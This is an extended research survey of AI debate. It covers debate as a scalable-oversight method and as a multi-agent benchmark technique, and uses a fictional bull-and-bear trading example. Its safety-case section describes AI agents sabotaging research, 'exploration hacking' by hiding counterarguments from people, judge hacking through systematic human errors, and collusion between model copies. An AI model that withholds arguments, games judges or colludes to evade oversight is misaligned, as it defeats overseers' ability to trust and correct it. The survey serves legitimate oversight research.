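According to Chen and colleagues, the debaters' messages can help a judge only if the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *M* | *X*₀) is greater than zero, where *Y* is the right answer, *M* the messages and *X*₀ the evidence available before the debate. This quantity measures how much *M* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *X*₀.

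If the judge were a perfect reasoner, a copy with the same training and the same reports would fail this test, because the judge could work out for itself anything the copy might point out. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about debate as a training method. It represents what each model knows as a region of a mathematical space and measures the angles between the two regions, which shrink to zero as the models' knowledge converges. These angles determine exactly how much debate adds. When two models have learned from identical data, a single-agent method reaches the same optimum as debate.

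Real judges are not perfect reasoners, and a model does not use everything it knows each time it answers. A person who is asked whether 8,051 is prime has all the facts needed to answer, but may still get it wrong. If someone tells them that it equals 83 times 97, they can check this in seconds. They have received no new evidence, only the result of a search they had not done. Young's theorem concerns the best that training can achieve, so it does not rule out this kind of help between copies that fall short of that best.

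The strongest case for same-model debate is that a copy with different instructions will search in a different place. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, asked models the same factual questions in different ways. When the question was whether small doses of the flavouring MSG harm people, for instance, one version asked for evidence that supports the claim and another for evidence that challenges it. The models' accuracy varied substantially with the wording. Like Estornell and Liu, Kim and Torr explain their result in terms of concepts, arguing that the wording changes which of the model's stored associations dominate the answer. A bear's prompt would do the same, and could bring up an objection that the model had stored but would not have mentioned when asked for a neutral view.

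The same finding also counts against the bear, because a prompt that asks for challenges helps when the claim is false and does harm when it is true. The judge receives two answers slanted in opposite directions and can't tell from the slant which is right. The benefit also may not require a debate. Kim and Torr built a system that adjusts one model's internal activity to produce several variants with different slants, then combines their outputs. They report that it matched or beat multi-agent debate with a fraction of the computation.

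The benefit of a second copy is likely to run out quickly as its messages become repetitive. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that introduces a new line of reasoning from disagreement that restates the conflict, and treats each further message from the same model as less likely to be new. The paper presents this as an assumption about the common case, and a well-chosen prompt could be an exception. A developer can test for an exception by checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends. A copy can pass that test only if examining a finished answer brings out ability that judging it unaided does not.

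Instructing the debaters to win also does not ensure that they say anything useful. Chen and colleagues analyse debate as a game in which each side cares only about the verdict. In one stable outcome, both sides talk without conveying any information and the judge ignores them, so competition alone does not guarantee an improvement over the starting evidence. The game can also have outcomes in which the messages are informative. Which outcome occurs depends on factors outside the rules of the game, such as whether the judge can check the debaters' claims.

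In the Halden debate, the manager can check the bear's point about acquired revenue against the fundamentals report, so the second copy is useful here even though it knows nothing the first did not. But no figure in the reports settles the bear's claim that 28 times earnings is too much to pay. If the model has learned a mistaken view of what pump makers are worth, the bull, the bear and a manager built on the same model will all start from that view.

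## Theory of debate as a way to oversee stronger AI

Running the bull and the bear in a trading system on the same model limits what the bear can add. Irving and colleagues chose copies of one model for oversight debate because they wanted debaters of equal strength. Their reasoning shows what a same-model debate needs to work, and a bull and a bear that rely on prompts alone lack most of it.

### Why lying should lose

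People can train an AI system on some tasks, such as labeling photographs, by showing it what to do. They can't demonstrate other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but may still be able to judge the result. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but it could also be wrong, and then someone has to point out that error too. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches a claim that a human judge can settle.

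The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a liar will usually lose to an honest opponent, and training both debaters to win will make both honest.

Each debate follows only one of the possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this with a game of Go. An amateur can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but can count the score when two experts finish a game, and the result is evidence about which player's moves were better.

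"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to compare what a judge can settle with and without debaters. Suppose the judge is a computer program that must finish in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems it can solve alone form the class P. If one AI system may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle every problem in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If a second system may reply, the first wins only with a proposal that survives every possible reply, and the judge can settle still harder problems. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so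 takes an astronomically long time.

A small example shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half, and she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second range, and Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16, and Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge has checked a few additions and now needs to know only that 15 is 3 times 5. Searching 16 numbers took four splits, and searching a million would take 20.

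The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. They also tried the game on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two players who saw the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the games. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so much of the advantage came from making the liar commit to a claim. The game was also easier to judge than a debate in words would be, because neither player could lie about what a pixel showed.

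### Why both debaters are copies

If Alice is a much stronger debater than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Giving both debaters the same weights keeps them about equally strong. It also lets the model train by self-play, improving by playing against itself as the Go program AlphaZero did. Each time Alice finds a more convincing lie, Bob gets practice at refuting it. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to detect, though perhaps still hard to refute.

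This works only if the copy can find the flaw. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The copy must also gain from exposing the flaw. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected this because nobody can measure honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. A zero-sum game gives each debater a reason to expose the other.

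*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment in training models on an AI judge's verdicts, uses a simple version of this rule in which Alice wins if her original answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not.

A prompted bull and bear differ from this design in almost every respect.

| | Oversight debate | Prompted bull and bear |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each debater chooses an answer, and both may choose the same one | The prompts fix both positions |
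| Effect of winning or losing | Training makes winning arguments more likely in later debates | The model stays the same |
| Scope of the dispute | The debaters narrow it to one claim | Each side makes several points |
| Judge | Weaker than the debaters | Often the same model or a stronger one |
| Later use | The trained model can answer without a debate | Every decision needs a new debate |

The lack of training matters most. The bear in the Apple log never mentioned the 34% fall in quarterly earnings per share. A bear in training could lose a debate for leaving out such a figure, and over many debates it would tend to learn to look for such figures. A prompted bear isn't trained on the outcome, so the same model is just as likely to miss the next one.

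Experiments on oversight debate also often use prompted debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran both sides on Claude Opus 4.5 with no additional training, assigning one a true statement and the other a false one. They told each debater to keep to a consistent general position because they feared that two models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into saying the same thing in different words.

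Training would not remove every difference. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin. The judge also can't see next year's share price for Halden, the fictional pump maker. The bull and the bear can narrow a dispute about last year's revenue to an entry in the accounts, but not a dispute about whether the price will rise.

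### Flaws that neither debater can locate

The PSPACE theorem does not cover a problem that arises because real debaters have limited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people with human judges. They fixed several faults in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post.

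*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows from the quick test that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. He picks a range, almost certainly the wrong one, and Alice divides it again. This repeats until one number is left. That number isn't a factor, so the judge decides for Alice.

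Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can win this way without being cleverer than Bob. A bear could have the same trouble with a valuation of Halden built on several hundred assumptions. If the valuation came to $400 for a $40 share, the bear could be confident that something was wrong but unable to name the faulty assumption.

### Rules that deal with obfuscation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose making one debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. They prove that, for suitable problems, the debater with the correct answer can then win with limited computing power, whatever strategy the opponent uses. They argue that training by self-play should therefore favour correct answers, because the correct side has the higher expected reward.

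For the theory to apply, the complete argument must be short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI that had written a large program would need to document how and why every part of it works.

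Their prover-estimator debate again lets Alice divide a claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. The debate continues on the claim she picked, and a human judges the last claim.

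Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, divides its possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither debater can guess which, so Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another division into ten it is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore earns very little by continuing. She also earns little for her original claim, because that reward depends on agreeing with Bob's first estimate, and Bob already knew that the number wasn't prime.

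The guarantee requires that an honest Alice be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. Otherwise, Bob could defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. If a correct argument is unstable, the rules reject it, which makes the debate less useful but does not help a false argument win.

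Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The proven bound on how much more grows eightfold with each extra claim in a division, so each division must be small. The protection against false answers holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits with simpler rules. Suppose both debaters accept that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of picking a paper she is wrong about. If Alice had said that only 50 papers meet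 the standard, a single mistake could change the answer, and Bob's chance of finding it might be one in 50. Bob could then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she would lose.

Checking a paper may require dividing the question again. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of succeeding at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 300 debates would expose it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

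This guarantee applies to each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to find a division that isn't too sensitive and answer every claim in it. The rules also treat the human verdict on the last claim as the truth. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules that use only the judge's verdicts, without knowledge of how the judge reaches them, can solve the same problem with substantially fewer human judgments, so they call their protocol "instance-optimal".

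An investment case often fails the sensitivity test because one false claim can overturn it. If the case for Halden needs all ten of its claims to be true and exactly one is false, checking one claim at random has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the error.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

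1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because training through debate continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim could fail if the agent deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. For instance, it might never try a strong counterargument because it wants to keep that argument hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and say that nobody can yet reliably rule it out. One test they suggest is to keep training Bob against an unchanging Alice. If her rewards barely fall, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

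The second claim holds only if the rules prevent obfuscated arguments and the arguments are stable. It also assumes that a debate which explored every possible argument would reach the truth, and Buhl and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, an experienced researcher may sense that an experiment is promising without being able to prove it step by step. Second, a dishonest debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last disputed claim would not notice.

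The third and fourth claims hold only if no single bad answer can do great harm, because continued training corrects an agent only after it has given a few bad answers. Buhl and colleagues don't think present techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind. They offer the sketch as a guide to the missing research.

They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest requirements. Judges' random errors tend to average out during training, but training rewards debaters for exploiting systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

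Narrowing a dispute can make a judge's errors easier to exploit. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the claims that a debate could end on. The judge would be 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims, but a debater that has learned where the errors are can steer the debate towards them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue that a judge must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average. A varied jury may help, because its members are less likely to make the same mistake. If the judges share a bias, a majority vote will keep it, however many judges there are.

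The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats these errors as a weak point and proposes rule changes as a partial remedy. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block certain claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Their design also uses a model to imitate the human judges, which adds the risk that this model will deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training.

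### When the debaters share a blind spot or an aim

A shared blind spot is a different problem from an obfuscated argument. In the example of the large number, Bob knew that Alice was wrong. If Alice and Bob share a blind spot, Bob believes the false claim and has no reason to challenge it. The original game fails because it depends on Bob to find the flaw. Making Alice write out her whole argument doesn't help if Bob reads the false step and accepts it. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the false claim a high probability, and Alice sees nothing to correct. Training can remove the blind spot only if some debates reach the false claim and the judge recognizes that it is false.

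The random checks of Li and colleagues are more reliable, because Bob doesn't need to suspect a claim to pick it. They still fail if the judge has the same blind spot, which is likely when the judge is another copy of the model. They also fail if everyone accepts a bad rule for combining the claims, such as trusting a majority of papers that all repeat one mistake.

The zero-sum reward fails if both debaters share an aim they care about more than winning, because one can then see a flaw in the other's argument and say nothing. Training can reward a debater for exposing flaws only if it sometimes does so, which is why Buhl and colleagues need evidence against exploration hacking. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an aim, since the same training produced both. The aim need not be harmful, as the drift towards agreement that Carro and colleagues tried to prevent would also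 leave the judge without real opposition.

A prompted bear gets no reward for exposing a flaw, so only its instructions keep it opposed to the bull. A developer could still use the random checks by having a simple program pick claims from the bull's case and compare them with the company's filings. These checks could catch errors that both debaters miss, but it would take many of them. If one claim were false in a memo with 54 claims, the average in Luo and colleagues' study, ten random checks would find it about 19% of the time.

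## Benchmark experiments that compare debate with voting and self-correction

The simplest way to test debate is to give agents questions with known answers and count how often they are right with and without it. Most of these experiments use peer debate, in which agents revise their own answers and then vote. Debate often scores much higher than a single answer, but most of that advantage disappears when it is compared with a majority vote without debate, or with agents that each reconsider their answers alone.

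### Early gains over a single answer

Du and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments with three copies of the model then used in ChatGPT, debating for two rounds. They compared debate with a single answer, an answer the model had reflected on and, for reasoning tasks, a majority vote.

| Task | Single answer | After reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
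| Grade-school maths | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | Not reported | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | Not reported | 71.1% |

Debate scored highest on every task. It beat voting by almost 13 points in arithmetic, a lead too large to attribute to chance, and by 4 points in grade-school maths, which is about the margin of error on each score. But the debates used more computation than the votes, so the experiments showed that debate could improve on a single answer without establishing that it was the best use of the extra computation.

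### Comparisons at equal cost

*Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared debate methods with stronger alternatives. Zhang et al. also observed that researchers often compare a new debate method only with a single, directly prompted model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited both studies and seven others. Debate beat a set of separately sampled answers in only 21% of the comparisons in Smit et al. and 19% of those in Zhang et al.

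The audit shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A system of communicating agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the gain disappeared against several sampled answers. Across the nine studies, such systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched alternatives. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits themselves, so this average doesn't show how often debate fails in general. In one study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, communicating agents scored 2 points higher on a roughly comparable budget.

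The audit includes a clear example from Choi and colleagues. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies of the model 71.5% and a majority vote of five copies 74.7%. The vote used the answers that the debaters gave before reading each other's. The debate started from the same answers, used more computation and was about 3 points less accurate than the vote.

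Counting answers understates what a debate costs, because the agents also pay to read. Developers measure both in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Suppose *K* agents answer over *T* rounds, including the initial one, and after the first round each agent reads the others' latest messages. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the debate then costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

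separate answers, where *r* is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. The first term covers the answers and the second covers reading the other agents' messages. With *r* = 0.2, five agents over three rounds write 15 answers at the cost of 23.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate between copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 250 difficult exam questions. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference was inconclusive, but debate is unlikely to beat voting by more than 3.5 points. When the agents instead read messages about unrelated questions, they scored 55.0%, so relevant messages added less than 2 points.

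Reading other agents' messages can also leave a model less room to reason. If a model can process 2,000 tokens in total, the question takes 200 and each message takes 300, an agent that reads four messages has 600 tokens left for its own reasoning, compared with 1,800 if it reads none. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, compared debate with voting under limits like this, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest under tight limits and nearly disappeared under a generous one. A developer can therefore avoid most of this loss by setting a generous limit, but the agents still have to process each other's messages.

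### Comparisons with self-correction

A debate shows agents each other's arguments and also gives them a second chance to answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two effects using teams of ten copies of one model. Each copy answered and then revised twice. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers with brief reasons. In self-correction, each copy received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A third set of teams read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every team voted at the end.

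The two tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school maths problems with larger and less familiar ones, and MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The last column gives the tokens used in debate as a multiple of those used in self-correction.

| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Token cost of debate |
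|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 3.4× |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 2.2× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 3.3× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 2.8× |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 2.7× |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six cases, although the differences for Llama were inconclusive. On GSM-Hard, Qwen teams improved just as much without seeing each other's responses as they did in debate, and they improved most when they read about unrelated problems. A single Qwen answer was right only 25.6% of the time, so comparing debate with that alone would have made debate look very effective.

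Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single Qwen agent a much higher limit on answer length and told it to work carefully and check its answer. It scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens per question, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The same approach failed for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where it scored 18.7%.

The design may have put debate at a disadvantage. Each agent saw at most 140 tokens of another agent's reasoning, which may be too little to check a long calculation. When agents could write only 350 tokens per turn on MMLU-Hard, 82% of the Ministral debaters' final responses were cut off before giving a usable answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens, as in the table, reduced the gap to 3 points. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to bad arguments may therefore come from the debate format.

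*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which agents answered 4,900 exam questions. The group vote was right 77.35% of the time after either debate or self-reflection, but debate used 57% more tokens. Compared with self-reflection, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which debate slightly beat voting on average and many of its gains and losses cancelled out.

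Individual agents did learn something from each other in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. On the 1,040 questions where they initially disagreed, their average accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after reflection and to 45.9% after debate. But an agent that adopts the majority's correct answer improves its own score without changing the result of the vote, so average individual accuracy can overstate how useful debate is to someone who only needs the group's answer.

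### How debates lose correct answers

One explanation for these results is conformity, the tendency of agents to adopt an answer because others hold it. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the most common answer among their peers between 26.5% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and test. These rates may overstate conformity. In their later test of a reasoning model, the rate also counted agents that already held the common answer. By that measure, 97% of agents conformed in the last round on MMLU-Hard, although only 2% changed their answers in that round.

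Batra and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they compared debate with reflection over the same number of rounds. They used groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. But all three agents agreed on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

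When a group began split two to one and ended in agreement, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. After twelve rounds of debate, at least 94% of the groups that had first disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reflected alone. By then, the three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while those that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

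A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability can be worse off after a debate, even if the debate slightly raises accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with five agents, debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, while agents answering separately were unanimously wrong on 2.4%. Disagreement before a debate can be a useful warning. In *L-MAD*, mid-sized models were right on about 70% of legal questions when their votes were unanimous and 48% when they were split.

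Batra and colleagues tested when agents change their answers by making them answer right after reading their peers' responses, before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answers in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% in reflection. So in many debates, an agent writes its reasons for changing its answer after the change has happened. A peer's reasoning without its answer influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answer without the reasoning, so the agents were not simply counting votes.

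Agents can also abandon a correct answer without following a majority. In five of Bertalanič and Fortuna's six cases, an agent with the right answer gave it up between 6.9% and 21.4% of the time when it revised. In the sixth, Ministral on GSM-Hard, the rate was 70.0%. Agents with a wrong answer corrected it between 8.0% and 18.9% of the time. Some losses occur even without other agents' arguments, since Qwen gave up right answers on GSM-Hard almost as often in self-correction (6.2%) as in debate (6.9%).

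A group can lose accuracy even when its agents are better at correcting mistakes than at keeping errors out. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are right, each wrong agent has a 20% chance of correcting itself and each right agent has a 10% chance of giving up its answer. Four agents improve and eight get worse. If *a* is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and *b* the chance of abandoning a right one, another round lowers average accuracy whenever it is already above

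*a* / (*a* + *b*),

which is two thirds in this example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold on the assumption that both chances stay constant. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's rates put it at about 42%. A single Llama agent scored 46.0%, and agents averaged 43.8% after debating, so they moved in the direction the formula predicts. The formula also suggests that debate has more to offer on questions that agents usually get wrong, as long as they can recognise a better answer.

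An agent may also keep the right answer but be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies held 1,754 debates. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and a correct minority was outvoted in another 10.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna found larger gaps, of up to 32 points, between how often at least one of a team's ten agents was right and how often the team was right.

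Debate does not cause all of that gap. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 14 points after debate and 21 after self-correction. At least one agent had the right answer on 88% of questions after self-correction, but on only 74% after debate. Ten agents that spread their guesses over four options will also include the right one fairly often by luck. A manager who weighs arguments instead of counting votes could choose the correct answer in some cases where only a minority gave it, but only if something in the argument shows that it is right.

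### Tasks and training that made debate useful

*When Debate Helps* sets out two conditions for debate to beat voting. At least one agent must propose the correct answer, and the group must have some way to recognise that answer when the majority is wrong. Several of the positive results meet both conditions.

Legal questions can meet these conditions because an agent can point to a passage for others to read. In *L-MAD*, debates between copies of Qwen3-8B, and between copies of Qwen3-30B, improved answers through substantive corrections and not just by combining votes. Debate did especially well when the answer required combining two articles of law. It also brought up clauses that a model answering alone had overlooked.

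Training can improve a model's ability to recognise correct answers in a debate. Liu and colleagues had a model write several answers to a maths problem, then showed it two of them and rewarded it if it reached the correct answer after reading both. In the most successful version, the two answers supported the two most common conclusions. Five copies of the trained model then held one round of debate on four maths tests. The average gain over the initial vote grew with model size, from 1.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 3.5 with 4 billion and 4.9 with 8 billion. Without the training, the 3-billion and 4-billion models gained only 0.8 and 0.1 points respectively.

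The gains were much larger on hard competition problems than on easier ones. Debate raised the accuracy of the largest trained model from 80% to 88% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but only from 88.0% to 88.2% on a more general maths test. These comparisons don't equalise compute, because the vote used five answers and the debate ten. A vote over 32 answers from the same model reached 93.6% on the competition problems. The experiment shows that training can make debate productive, but not that debate takes the least compute to reach a given accuracy.

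In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that the number of debating agents can affect accuracy. On 1,000 difficult exam questions, a single Qwen3-32B agent scored 66.5%, two debating copies scored 66.6% and three scored 72.1%. On commonsense questions, three copies scored 85.6%, almost the same as a single agent's 85.5%. The researchers don't report results for a vote among separate answers, so the gain on the exam questions may have come partly from having three answers to count rather than from the debate.

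Yao and colleagues also tested two debaters with a judge, which is closer to the setup with the bull, the bear and the manager. With Qwen3-32B in all three roles, accuracy on the exam questions rose to 71.1%. But when the debaters initially disagreed and one of them was right, the judge chose a wrong answer 46% of the time. The debaters were free to change their answers, and the researchers varied how agreeable each debater was. Groups without a judge did worst when every debater was highly agreeable. Pairing an agreeable debater with a more independent one gave the best results.

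Agents given different evidence should also have useful information to exchange, but a small model may fail to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for each choice among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, so that only their combined information favoured the right option. Debate scored 18.2%, better than the 1.0% from a vote using nearly the same amount of compute but worse than the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence on only 6% of questions. A single agent given all the evidence scored 92.5%.

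### Tests on more capable models

Most of these experiments use models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates of conformity and abandoned answers may not apply to frontier models. However, debate still did worse than self-correction when Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a larger model. Teams of Qwen2.5-32B agents scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-correction, and an average of 96.5% of agents agreed by the end of the debates.

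A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, did better. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 86% for the initial vote and 87% for self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72%, slightly below both alternatives. Each test had only 100 questions, so these differences amount to a few questions.

Popular benchmarks have become too easy to show whether debate beats voting for the strongest models. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a vote of three answers from frontier-strength models scored 94.4% on MMLU and 99.0% on grade-school maths, while five rounds of debate scored 93.8% and 99.0%. These scores left little room for improvement, and with about 200 questions per test, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 4 points.

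*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Chat on a harder task, deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies took the roles of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They answered separately, read each other's arguments and answered again. Fixed rules then combined their verdicts, usually by majority. Across six benchmarks, the panel did between 8.5 points better and 4.4 points worse than a single GPT-5 mini agent. It was reliably better on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one, and the results on the other three were inconclusive.

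Because the panel used a different model from the single agent, these figures don't isolate the effect of debate. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on the benchmark with the largest gain, the result went from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 1.3. Comparisons within the panel are more informative. On one benchmark, agents scored 83.6% when they could see the earlier discussion and 78.8% when it was hidden, which is some evidence that the exchange itself can help a recent model.

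Even so, the typical second-round argument meant nearly the same thing as one an agent had already written in the first round. Much of the difference between the panel and the single agent came from a change in strictness. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel accepted far more supported claims and caught about as many unsupported ones. On another, it caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones. Panels also tended to reject claims when the skeptic spoke first and accept them when the advocate did. On a benchmark of scientific claims, accuracy varied between 73% and 81% depending on the speaking order.

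Ji also tried to improve the role prompts automatically. A new prompt for the skeptic raised accuracy by about 5 points in two comparisons. But 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under every set of prompts, so many of the copies' errors did not depend on how their roles were worded.

Newer models may also be less willing to change their positions. In Qian's experiment on opinion questions, models from the GPT-5.6 family switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns when two agents debated. Most of the agents that switched had first said they strongly agreed with a peer that had challenged them. When two copies of one model debated, an agent that said this always switched. Agents that said they leaned towards disagreement switched at most 3% of the time. This stability would protect wrong answers from good arguments just as well as it would protect correct answers from bad ones.

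## Measurements of shared errors and tests of mixing models

Most debates in these benchmark experiments ran on copies of one model. The usual suggestion for improving them is to mix models, for example by running the bull on one company's model and the bear on another's. Mixing can help only where the two models make different mistakes, and comparisons of hundreds of models show that different models' mistakes overlap heavily.

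### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones will match a third of the time. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair matched 60% of the time. Across 349 models on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the average was 42%. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, so random picks would have matched only 13% of the time.

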